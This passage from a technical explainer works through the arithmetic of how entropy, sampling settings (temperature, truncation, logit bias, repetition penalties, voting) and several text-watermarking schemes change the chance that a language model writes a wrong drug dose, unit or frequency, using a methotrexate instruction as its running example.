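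He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, give a mathematical reason to look for decisive tokens at uncertain positions. Let I be the mutual information between the next token and the outcome, meaning how much, on average, learning whether the final answer was right would reduce uncertainty about which token the model chose. It equals the token's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the outcome is known:

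I(token; outcome) = H(token) − H(token | outcome) ≤ H(token)

The inequality holds because the remaining entropy can't be negative. If the unit after "7.5" has an entropy of 0.059 nats, the choice of unit and the correctness of the instruction can share at most 0.059 nats of information. Higher entropy only raises this limit, so the choice between "begin" and "start" may have an entropy of 0.69 nats and still share no information with the outcome.

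The bound applies to tokens that the model draws from its own distribution. A model that almost always writes "mg" will rarely get the unit wrong, but if an intervention makes "mcg" more common, the original entropy doesn't limit the harm. The bound is therefore compatible with the noise experiment in *ReQAT*, where low-entropy tokens mattered most.

### Confident errors

Wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and the maximum entropy of an answer into one score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score detected false answers better than any other method that used only one generated answer and the model's output probabilities. It did about as well as methods that generate several answers and compare them.

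The relationship does not hold when a model has learned something false. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), correct and false answers overlapped at an entropy of around 0.4, where the model confidently repeated common misconceptions. That study's system searches outside documents when its entropy is high, so it would skip the search in these cases. Ye and colleagues found a similar overlap for individual tokens. Many incorrect factual tokens had low perplexity (one divided by the token's probability), so the model had given them high probability.

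Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) counts an error as this kind if the model can answer the question correctly, gives a wrong answer to a naturally worded prompt, and has a certainty in that answer above a set threshold. The measured rate therefore depends on the threshold and on how researchers establish that the model can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that existing methods of reducing hallucinations had little effect on such errors.

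According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident wrong answer, so most published hallucination rates can't be read as rates of confident error. The paper calls a confident error a "semantic illusion" if rewording the question, giving a different instruction or changing the decoding settings produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none of these changes does. Confabulations are hard to detect and are the hardest kind to correct, even with outside information.

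Protecting low-entropy positions could do harm in the case of a semantic illusion. If the correct instruction is "once weekly" but the model writes "once daily" by default, a different sampling setting might occasionally produce the right answer. A rule that preserves the model's most confident choices would keep the error.

### What an entropy threshold would catch and miss

The table applies a threshold of 0.695 nats to the methotrexate instruction and one other phrase. The probabilities are invented.

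| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Effect of protecting positions below 0.695 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mg" after "7.5" | mg 0.99, milligrams 0.009, mcg 0.001 | 0.06 | Protects a critical word |
| "it" in "Do not take it daily" | it 0.95, this 0.05 | 0.20 | Protects a harmless word |
| The word after "once", from a model that has the schedule wrong | daily 0.97, weekly 0.03 | 0.13 | Protects a dangerous error |
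| The side in "left knee" | left 0.5, right 0.5 | 0.69 | Protects a coin toss |
| Start of the dose, when the prompt doesn't name the disease | 7 at 0.4, 10 at 0.3, 15 at 0.2, 25 at 0.1 | 1.28 | Leaves a critical word exposed |
| "Take" at the start | Take 0.4, Start 0.3, Begin 0.2, Use 0.1 | 1.28 | Leaves a harmless word open |

The dose and the opening verb have identical probabilities and therefore identical entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. The choice in the "left knee" row is between two tokens, and such a choice can never have an entropy above 0.693 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. It therefore falls below a threshold of 0.695 nats however uncertain the model is. A watermark that skipped this position would not make the odds worse, but ordinary sampling would still name the wrong side half the time. If the threshold were in bits, two-token choices more even than about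 81 to 19 would exceed it.

Lowering the threshold would open more harmless words to the watermark, but also more critical words that the model is slightly unsure of. Raising it would protect more uncertain doses and disease terms, but leave fewer of the positions a watermark needs. In the reasoning that Wang and colleagues measured, a threshold of 0.672 already left only a fifth of positions open. Protecting disease terms with entropy values up to 4 would leave far fewer open, and would still protect the wrong "daily".

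## The arithmetic of temperature, truncation and logit bias

Suppose a model has written "Take methotrexate 7.5" and gives "mg" a probability of 0.99. If, for simplicity, we count every other token as an error, ordinary sampling produces an error 1% of the time. The softmax formula determines how much temperature, truncation and logit bias each change that error rate, and the result depends heavily on how many tokens share the 1%.

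### Temperature

The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits: pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Dividing every logit by the temperature T divides that difference by T, so the new odds are

exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T) = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1/T)

A temperature of T raises the odds of one token over another to the power 1/T. If "mg" has a probability of 99% and "mcg" has the remaining 1%, the odds for "mg" are 99 to one. At a temperature of 1.5, they fall to 99^(2/3), or 21.4 to one, and the chance of an error is 1/(1 + 21.4), or 4.5%. At 0.7, the odds rise to 709 to one, and the chance of an error falls to 0.14%.

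If the same 1% is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.001%. The odds for "mg" against any one of them are 99,000 to one, which a temperature of 1.5 reduces to 2,140 to one. The 1,000 tokens then have a combined weight of 1,000 against 2,140 for "mg", so the chance of an error is 1,000/3,140, or 32%.

| Temperature | Error with one rival | Error with 1,000 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
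| 0.7 | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 76% |

For n equal rivals that share a total probability ε, the odds of an error are

n^(1 − 1/T) × (ε/(1 − ε))^(1/T)

Only the first factor depends on n. With 1,000 rivals, it is 10 at a temperature of 1.5 and 32 at a temperature of 2. Below a temperature of 1, the exponent is negative, so a long tail makes errors rarer. The tail matters because raising the temperature multiplies small probabilities by more than large ones. At 1.5, a lone rival goes from 1% to 4.5%, while each of the thousand goes from 0.001% to 0.032%, a 32-fold increase. This difference is hard to detect from entropy, which is 0.06 nats with one rival and 0.13 with a thousand, both far below the SWEET thresholds.

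Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, call a position like this a "lock", where one token has most of the probability but a tail of distractors keeps some. At a "fork", several tokens are good choices. The same temperature applies to both, so raising it enough to vary the choice of token at forks also makes distractors more likely at locks.

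Most of the 32% is obvious nonsense, so it is not a rate of dangerous errors. Nonsense can derail the text that follows, but a 4.5% chance of "mcg" could still do more harm.

Default temperatures are usually lower than this. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0. When the right token is this far ahead of its only rival, a temperature of 1.0 leaves the chance of error at 1%, and lower settings reduce it, to 0.05% at 0.6.

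### Several critical tokens in one text

A discharge letter that lists seven drugs, each with a dose, a unit and a frequency, has at least twenty critical tokens. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If each position has one alternative token, the chance of at least one error in the letter is 3% at a temperature of 0.7 and 60% at 1.5. Keeping that chance at 1% would require an error rate of about 0.05% per token.

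The calculation does not require tokens to be fully independent. The chance that a letter has no errors is the product of each token's chance of being right, given that all the earlier tokens were right. If that chance is 99% for every token, the 18% is exact. A first error may make later ones more likely, for instance if the model copies a wrong drug name from one sentence to the next. This increases the number of errors in the letter but not the chance that it has any.

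The independence assumption matters more if the 1% is an average over many letters. The share of letters containing an error could then range from 1%, if the errors all fall in the same letters (perhaps those with a confusing prompt), to 20%, if no letter has more than one. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a given average.

But the average may rise as the text gets longer, because of prefix drift. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that long outputs fail because small sampling errors accumulate, each taking the model further from the kind of text it was trained on. If so, a 1% rate measured on short replies would underestimate the rate near the end of a long one.

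### Truncation

Truncation can remove the low-probability tail before any token is sampled from it. Three common settings are top-k with k = 40, top-p with p = 0.95, and min-p with a minimum of 0.05 times the top token's probability.

At a temperature of 1, top-p keeps only "mg", whose probability of 0.99 exceeds the 0.95 threshold. Min-p also keeps only "mg", since its cutoff is 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495, and even a lone rival has a probability of just 0.01. Both rules reduce the error to zero. Top-k keeps a lone rival because it ranks second. When there are a thousand rivals, top-k keeps 39 of them, and the error falls to 0.04%.

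At higher temperatures, the result depends on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. According to Roush and colleagues, widely used programs for running models (Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. The table shows the chance of an error in each case.

| Rule | One rival, T = 1.5 | One rival, T = 2 | 1,000 rivals, T = 1.5 | 1,000 rivals, T = 2 |
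|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 4.5% | 9.1% | 32% | 76% |
| Top-k, either order | 4.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Top-p, temperature first | 0 | 9.1% | 28% | 75% |
| Min-p, temperature first | 0 | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p or min-p, truncation first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p handles the long tail badly because it keeps adding tokens until they total 95% of the probability. At a temperature of 1.5, "mg" has only 68%, so top-p also keeps 843 of the thousand rivals. Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the top token, and a rival 2,140 times less likely than "mg" falls far below the cutoff. When there is a single strong rival, both rules stop excluding it at a temperature a little above 1.5.

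Applying temperature before or after truncation makes no difference to top-k, because temperature never changes which k tokens are most probable. The order does matter for top-p and min-p. If truncation comes first, these rules use the model's original probabilities, and temperature can then only redistribute probability among the remaining tokens.

Real models show the same growth in the tail. Roush and colleagues applied temperature first, then counted the tokens that survived truncation at each step. When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the median count for top-p at 0.9 rose from 2 to about 90,000, which is most of a typical vocabulary. For min-p at 0.1, it rose from 1 to 14. Truncating before applying temperature doesn't fully keep the tail out of top-p sampling, because top-p keeps much of it even at a temperature of 1 when the model's distribution is flat.

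Another truncation rule, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature scales the gaps between logits and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. Min-k, which cuts off tokens at a sharp drop in the logits, is also meant to be unaffected by temperature. In an example from *Min-k Sampling* (2026), it kept only "Paris" after "The capital of France is" at temperatures of both 1 and 5.

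### Logit bias

Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e^b. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and its only rival has 1%, so the rival's odds are 1 to 99. A bias of 2 on the rival multiplies its odds by 7.4, which gives 7.4 to 99, or a probability of 7%. A bias of 5 multiplies them by 148 and raises the probability to 60%. The two tokens are equally likely at a bias of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99.

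A logit bias applies wherever the word could occur, which a user who wants more of that word in one context might not expect. Someone who adds 5 to the logit of "daily" to get more tips for daily life also adds 5 to it after "methotrexate 7.5 mg once", where the next word should be "weekly". Many watermarks also add a logit bias.

Temperature changes the strength of a logit bias if the software adds the bias before dividing the logits by the temperature. With a bias of 5 and a temperature of 0.7, the rival's probability is 64% if the software adds the bias first and 17% if it divides first. The same settings can therefore have very different effects in different programs.

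### Repetition penalties

Models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and many programs offer a repetition penalty to prevent it. If a token has already appeared, the common version divides its logit by a number θ when the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ when the logit is negative. *LZ Penalty* (2025) gives 1.2 as a standard value for θ.

A repetition penalty can make a model less likely to copy a dose correctly. In vLLM, the penalty applies to tokens that appear in the prompt as well as those in the reply, according to the *sampling params* documentation. Suppose the model is about to repeat a dose of 7.5 mg from the prompt. The "7" has a logit of 20 and a probability of 0.99, and the only alternative is "10", which isn't in the prompt and has a logit of 15.4. A penalty of 1.2 divides the logit of "7" to give 16.7. The gap between the logits shrinks from 4.6 to 1.3, and the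 chance of writing "10" rises from 1% to 22%. If the prompt contains both numbers, the penalty divides both logits and acts like a temperature of 1.2 between them, so the chance of writing "10" is only 2%.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, derives the exact condition for the penalty to overturn a top token with a positive logit z when the runner-up is new to the text. The runner-up wins if the gap between their logits is smaller than

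z(1 − 1/θ)

For a logit of 20 and a θ of 1.3, the limit is 4.62. The gap in the example is 4.60, just below the limit, so "10" becomes the most likely token and even greedy decoding writes the wrong dose. On a 7-billion-parameter code model, the formula predicted almost perfectly which tokens would change. In another code model, a θ of 1.3 cut the share of valid JSON from 97% to 23%, because JSON has to reuse the same brackets, commas and quotation marks.

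The effect also depends on the overall level of the model's logits, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but the "7" would then lose only 1.7 at a θ of 1.2, and the error would be 5% instead of 22%. Hollows found that the median top logit ranged from 13 to 25 in four of five models and was −161 in the fifth, so the same θ has different strengths in different models. Applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities removes this dependence. It would also leave the error in the example at 1.0%, because the logarithm of 0.99 is so close to zero that multiplying it by 1.2 barely changes it. But such a penalty is often too weak to break a loop of confident tokens.

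Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

new logit = z − α × (number of earlier uses) − β × (1 if used before, otherwise 0)

Frequency and presence penalties work like a negative logit bias on tokens that have already appeared. In vLLM they count only tokens in the reply, so a dose in the prompt doesn't trigger them, but they can still cause errors in a long reply. Suppose a medication list has used "mg" for nine drugs. With a frequency penalty α of 0.5, the logit for "mg" is 4.5 lower at the tenth. If "mcg" has not yet appeared and would otherwise have a probability of 1%, with "mg" at 99%, the penalty raises "mcg" to 48%.

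DRY (*Don't Repeat Yourself*; Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) is more selective because it penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence copied from earlier in the text. It leaves a single reused "mg" alone but suppresses exact copies of sequences such as dosing instructions. The penalty is λβ^(n − L), where n is the length of the match so far, L is the length at which penalties start, and λ and β set the strength. If the prompt contains "methotrexate 7.5 mg once weekly" and the model has copied everything up to "once", the match is nine tokens long under the split used earlier. With λ = 1, β = 1.5 and L = 2, "weekly" loses about 17 from its logit, far more than a lead of 4.6. Line breaks, colons and some other marks interrupt a match, but this phrase contains none of them.

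### Why these rules cannot correct a wrong favourite

So far, the correct token has been the most probable one. Suppose instead that "weekly" is correct, but the model gives it a probability of 0.4 and gives "daily" 0.6.

Under temperature and all the truncation rules above, a token that starts at least as probable as another stays at least as probable, except possibly when the two are tied at a cutoff. Temperature preserves the order because it raises every probability to the same power, 1/T. Truncation removes tokens only from the bottom of the ranking and scales up the rest by a common factor, so it preserves the order too.

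Let w be the wrong favourite and r the right token, and write q for the probabilities after the rule. Since p(w) ≥ p(r), it follows that q(w) ≥ q(r). The two can't add up to more than 1, so

q(r) ≤ 1/2

If the model ranks a wrong token above the right one, no rule that keeps the ranking can make the right token more likely than the wrong one, or give it a probability above one half. Combining the rules doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature, top-k and top-p, applied in any order, keep the top few tokens of the model's ranking and raise the odds between them to the power 1/T. Changing the order only changes how many tokens are left.

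Lowering the temperature makes this error more frequent. The odds for "daily" are 1.5 to one, so its probability is 60% at a temperature of 1, 64% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces it only to 55%, and in a real vocabulary some of the probability it lost would go to words in the tail instead of the right word. Truncation can also make the error certain. If "daily" has a probability of 0.97 and "weekly", the right word, has 0.03, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 both remove "weekly".

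Logit bias and repetition penalties can change the ranking of candidate words. A bias of 2 on "weekly" would raise its probability from 40% to 83%. But whoever sets the bias has to know that "weekly" is right, and the same bias would favour the wrong word for a drug that patients take every day.

### Repeated sampling and voting

A system can also generate several replies and choose the most common answer. This works well against errors caused by the random draw. If each reply has a 1% chance of giving the wrong unit, the chance that at least two of three replies are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.03%. A separate vote on each of the twenty critical items would reduce the risk for the whole letter from 18% to 0.6%. The system would first have to extract the items and treat "once weekly" and "once a week" as the same answer.

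Majority voting increases the error rate when most replies are wrong. If a single reply has a 60% chance of wrongly containing "daily", the majority of eleven replies is wrong 75% of the time. With more replies, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often.

That answer can differ from the one greedy decoding gives, because the ranking argument applies to one position after one fixed opening. Suppose the model starts with "Take" 40% of the time and then writes "daily" with a probability of 0.6. The other 60% of the time it starts with "Start", "Begin" or "Use" and then writes "daily" with a probability of 0.2. If "Take" is the most likely opening, greedy decoding always gives "daily". Across all openings, however, "daily" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%, and a vote among eleven replies would choose "weekly" 83% of the time. Voting can therefore recover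 an answer that the model usually gives but greedy decoding misses.

This works only if the replies vary, and at a temperature of zero they would normally be identical. At higher temperatures, a split vote can at least signal that a person should check the answer, but an error with a high probability often produces no split. For example, if "daily" has a probability of 0.97 regardless of the opening, all eleven replies agree on it 72% of the time.

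## How text watermarks work, and how they depend on entropy

The simplest text watermarks add a bias to the logits of a set of favoured tokens. The set changes at every step according to a secret key. Someone with the key can later test whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark. To choose each token, the software takes four steps:

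1. It computes a hash of the preceding token or tokens, usually together with a secret key. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the hash to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples as usual.

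A detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, G. In a text of T tokens that someone wrote without the watermark, about γT should be green by chance. The z-score gives the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked 200-token text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model, OPT-1.3B, continue news articles with δ = 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of 8.4.

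They counted a text as watermarked if its z-score was above 4, which should happen by chance for about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of the watermarked texts. With δ = 1 they detected 76.7%.

Many studies instead report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of watermarked texts that score above a threshold exceeded by 1% of unwatermarked texts. If z-scores follow a normal distribution, that threshold is 2.33, or 117 green tokens out of 200. Real text doesn't fit that distribution exactly. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 12 of 500 unwatermarked texts (2.4%) exceeded the nominal 1% threshold. Even a true 1% rate is high for some uses, since a hospital that checked 1,000 letters written by its doctors would wrongly flag about ten.

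### A near-certain word under a green list

Suppose "mg" has a probability of 0.99 after "7.5", "mcg" has the remaining 0.01, and half the vocabulary is green. Each token is equally likely to be green or red, so the two tokens have four equally likely colourings.

| Colouring | Chance of "mcg" at δ = 2 | Chance of "mcg" at δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both green | 1% | 1% |
| Both red | 1% | 1% |
| "mg" green, "mcg" red | 0.14% | 0.007% |
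| "mg" red, "mcg" green | 6.9% | 60% |
| Average | 2.3% | 15.5% |

When both tokens have the same colour, the bias cancels out. When the colours differ, favouring the wrong token raises the error rate by much more than favouring the right one lowers it, because an error rate of 1% can fall by at most one percentage point. Wu and colleagues use the same probabilities to show that green lists distort the distribution, but their vocabulary has only two tokens, one green and one red. The average error rates would then be 3.5% and 30%.

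Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the bias to have little effect where one word is clearly best. Their simpler "hard" version forbids red tokens altogether, so it could prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". With the softer bias, the risk depends on how far the right word leads. If "mcg" starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, its average probability rises only to 0.024% at δ = 2 and 0.37% at δ = 5. At the original 1%, "mg" leads by 4.6 in the logits, so with a δ of 5 even greedy decoding picks "mcg" when "mcg" is green and "mg" is red.

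A long tail of unlikely tokens matters less here than it does for temperature. If 1,000 tokens share the 1% equally, the average error is still 2.3% at δ = 2 and 22% at δ = 5. Truncation helps only if it is applied before the watermark. Top-p at 0.95 would normally remove "mcg", but in the bad colouring a bias of 2 lowers "mg" to 93%, which is below the threshold, so top-p keeps both tokens.

These averages apply to one position. In the discharge letter with twenty critical tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 18% without a watermark. If the colourings are independent, that chance rises to 37% at δ = 2 and 97% at δ = 5.

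### Watermarks that leave the average unchanged

Distribution-preserving watermarks avoid this increase, because each token keeps its original probability when averaged over random keys.

**Gumbel-max sampling.** The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this method in 2022 while working at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes it as replacing some of the model's entropy with the output of a pseudorandom function, one whose results look random to anyone without the key. As *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) sets out, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to produce a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the smallest value of

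−ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ

Suppose "mg" gets u = 0.5. Its value is 0.693/0.99, or 0.70. For "mcg" to be chosen, −ln(u)/0.01 must be below 0.70, so its u must be above 0.993.

Over random keys, each value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. If the events are independent, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The probabilities sum to 1, so token i is chosen with probability exactly pᵢ. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) states this as a theorem. A detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether those for the tokens in the text are unusually high.

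**Tournament sampling.** *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens. For each round of a knockout tournament, the hash gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random. In each match, the candidate with the higher score for that round wins, and ties are broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token. A detector checks whether the text's average score is high.

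In one round between two candidates, both are "mg" 98.01% of the time, both are "mcg" 0.01% of the time, and they differ 1.98% of the time. When they differ, each is equally likely to win, averaged over keys, so the chance of "mcg" is 0.01% plus half of 1.98%, which is exactly 1%. The same argument works for any distribution and any number of rounds.

This no longer holds with more than two competitors per match. With three, a single "mcg" can beat two copies of "mg" if it has the higher score, and one round raises the average chance of "mcg" to 1.24%. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a distortionary setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduces text quality.

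SynthID-Text runs after temperature and truncation. If top-p has already removed "mcg", every candidate is "mg" and the watermark can't change it.

**DiPmark**, by Wu and colleagues, uses the key and the preceding tokens to put the vocabulary in a random order. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order, on a line from 0 to 1. In the simplest setting, it removes the probability in the first half of the line and doubles the probability in the second half. A parameter α can shrink both regions and leave the middle of the line unchanged.

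If "mcg" comes first, it occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.01, and DiPmark removes it. If it comes last, DiPmark doubles its probability to 2%. The average is again 1%. This works for any token because an order and its exact reverse are equally likely, and reversing the order moves each stretch of probability to its mirror-image position. DiPmark therefore doubles in one order whatever it removes in the other. The detector counts tokens from the later part of each order, much as it would count green tokens.

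### What the guarantee leaves out

A company that watermarks its model doesn't draw a new key for every token. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee of an unchanged output distribution holds on average over keys and assumes that no hash repeats. With a fixed key, they measured a small but statistically significant effect of DiPmark on one model's reasoning.

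The next table gives the chance of "mcg" for the least favourable combination of key and preceding tokens, and how often such a combination occurs.

| Watermark | Average over keys | Least favourable combination | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 1 in 4 |
| Green list, δ = 5 | 15.5% | 60% | 1 in 4 |
| DiPmark | 1% | 2% | 1 in 2 |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 1% | 2% | 1 in 4 |
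| Gumbel-max | 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 |

DiPmark never more than doubles a token's probability. Gumbel-max turns a 1% chance of error in every context into a certain error in one context in a hundred. The overall number of errors doesn't change, but the same sentence could be wrong for every patient who receives it. SynthID-Text becomes more like Gumbel-max with more rounds, because each round can shift the odds further. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30, after which the key and context largely determine the token.

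This also undermines repeated sampling. *Mark My Words* (2023) notes that with Gumbel-max, the same key and prompt always produce the same output. If that output has the wrong unit, all eleven replies in a vote would have it too, even if the original model gave the wrong unit only 1% of the time. SynthID-Text keeps more variety, but Dathathri and colleagues found that it also makes replies to the same prompt more alike.

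Contexts can also recur within a reply. In a medication list, the tokens "mg once daily ." may appear many times, and each time the hash and the resulting preferences are the same. This can push a model into repetitive loops. A longer window of preceding tokens would repeat less often, but it would make the watermark easier to damage, because editing one token changes the hash for every later token whose window includes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest a window of only two or three tokens for the basic rule.

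SynthID-Text handles repetition by masking, which means that if it has already used the current window to mark a token, it samples the next token without a watermark. DiPmark keeps a similar history. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish guarantees of increasing strength. The weakest covers the average distribution of a single token, a stronger one covers a whole reply, and the strongest covers several replies together. Masking within each reply achieves the whole-reply guarantee. Covering several replies requires remembering the windows from earlier replies, which leaves fewer tokens to mark. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that existing ways of choosing keys must eventually reuse one, so none of them can preserve the distribution over an unlimited number of replies.

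Whether a watermark can alter a dose that the model copies from the prompt depends on whether its masking history includes the prompt. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that the standard SynthID-Text code starts each reply with an empty history, so it marks copied text like any other. Desyatirikov also tested a version that first enters the prompt into the history. He had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model copy a number and then choose one of four fruits, and measured how much the chance of its usual choice varied with the number's last digit. The range was 0.91 with the standard code and 0.10 with the modified version, the same as without a watermark. Under the modified version, a model that has copied four tokens of "methotrexate 7.5 mg once weekly" can copy the next one without interference from the watermark.

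Some variants give up the guarantee of preserving the model's distribution to make replies more varied. GumbelSoft adds the key's random noise to the logits but then samples from a softmax instead of taking the top token. With a softmax temperature of 1, the average chance of "mcg" would be 3.7% instead of 1%. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that GumbelSoft's inventors did not show that it preserves the distribution exactly, even for a single step. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that a modified Gumbel scheme, which also draws the noise first and samples afterwards, preserves a uniform distribution but not distributions in general.

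### Why a near-certain token carries almost no signal

A watermark biases the model's choice among tokens, so it has little effect where only one token is likely. With a green list at δ = 2, the token after "7.5" is green 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Where thousands of tokens are equally likely, the chosen token is green 88% of the time. A text made only of these high-entropy positions would reach an average z-score of 4 after 28 tokens, while one made only of positions like the one after "7.5" would need about 13,800.

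About seven-eighths of the extra 1.7 percentage points come from the colouring in which "mg" is red, where the watermark makes the model wrongly write "mcg" more often. The rest comes from the opposite colouring, where the watermark makes that error less frequent.

Distribution-preserving watermarks have the same weakness. With Gumbel-max, the number u assigned to the chosen token averages 1/(1 + p), where p is the token's probability. The average is 0.5 in unwatermarked text. It rises to 0.8 for a watermarked token with a probability of 0.25, which a detector can pick up quickly, but only to 0.5025 for one with a probability of 0.99.

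Kirchenbauer and colleagues express the relationship for green lists with a measure they call spike entropy:

S = Σᵢ pᵢ / (1 + zpᵢ)

Here z is a constant that depends on γ and δ, not the z-score. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, it is 0.76. Spike entropy is then 0.57 when one token is certain and close to 1 when a large vocabulary is evenly spread. Assuming random green lists and ordinary sampling, they prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least

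0.88 × T × (average spike entropy)

When the model is certain of every token, this bound is half of T, the same as chance. The news continuations had an average spike entropy of 0.807, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The observed average was 159.5.

The texts missed in that experiment were mostly predictable. The detector found every text in the three-quarters with the highest spike entropy. One text it missed was a hockey report that had a fixed pattern of dates, times and statistics and scored only 2.4. Another was a memorised news article that the model reproduced almost word for word, which scored −1.1. A medication list has a fixed pattern like the hockey report's, and many of its words are critical.

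### How much entropy a watermark needs

The green-list theorem covers only one method. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) asked what any watermark can achieve if nobody without the key can notice it. Their definition of undetectable requires more than preserving the average. An observer must be unable to tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending as many prompts as a computer could process in a reasonable time and choosing each based on earlier answers.

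Their method first converts tokens to bits. For each bit, the key produces a number u between 0 and 1, and the software writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1. The detector scores a 1 as ln(1/u) and a 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). In unrelated text each bit scores 1 on average. In watermarked text it scores

1 + H

where H is the entropy of that bit in nats. The watermark's average signal is therefore equal to the entropy. A bit that is a coin toss adds 0.69, while a bit with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.056.

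To avoid reusing random numbers across replies, the software samples the beginning of each reply normally. Once that opening is unpredictable enough to be almost certainly unique, the software combines it with the key to mark the rest of the reply. The detector tries every possible opening of the text it is checking.

Christ and colleagues measure the randomness in a particular text by its empirical entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would produce it. A token with a probability of 0.99 contributes 0.0145 bits, and one with a probability of 0.25 contributes 2 bits. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography), they prove that their watermark is undetectable, almost never flags unrelated text, and almost always works if the text's empirical entropy is at least proportional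 to

λ√L

L is the length in bits, and λ is a security parameter. Larger values of λ make the scheme harder to break. The random variation in the detector's total score grows with √L, and the signal has to stand out from it, so a text four times as long needs only twice as much entropy.

They also prove a limit on every possible scheme. Suppose a watermark rarely flags unrelated text but marks a noticeable share of replies with an empirical entropy of t bits or less. At most 2ᵗ replies to a prompt can be that predictable. Someone without the key can therefore repeat the prompt, a number of times that grows exponentially with t, and detect the change in how often each reply appears. If a dosing question has only a few likely answers, t is small and the test needs few repetitions. A watermark that reliably marked those answers would have to change how often the model gives them.

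Christ and colleagues' detector needs a long stretch of unedited text. Later schemes survived scattered edits, but needed many tokens whose empirical entropy grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduced the requirement to one bit per token, in a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage.

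The watermarking software assigns a secret bit to every token in the vocabulary and generates a code that looks like random bits. At each step it draws two tokens from the model's distribution. If their secret bits differ, it keeps the token that matches the next bit of the code. If the bits are the same, it picks either token at random. The code can tolerate many mismatches, so the detector still works after someone replaces nearly half the tokens at random. The proof assumes that a well-known problem, solving linear equations when some of the answers are wrong, is very hard for computers.

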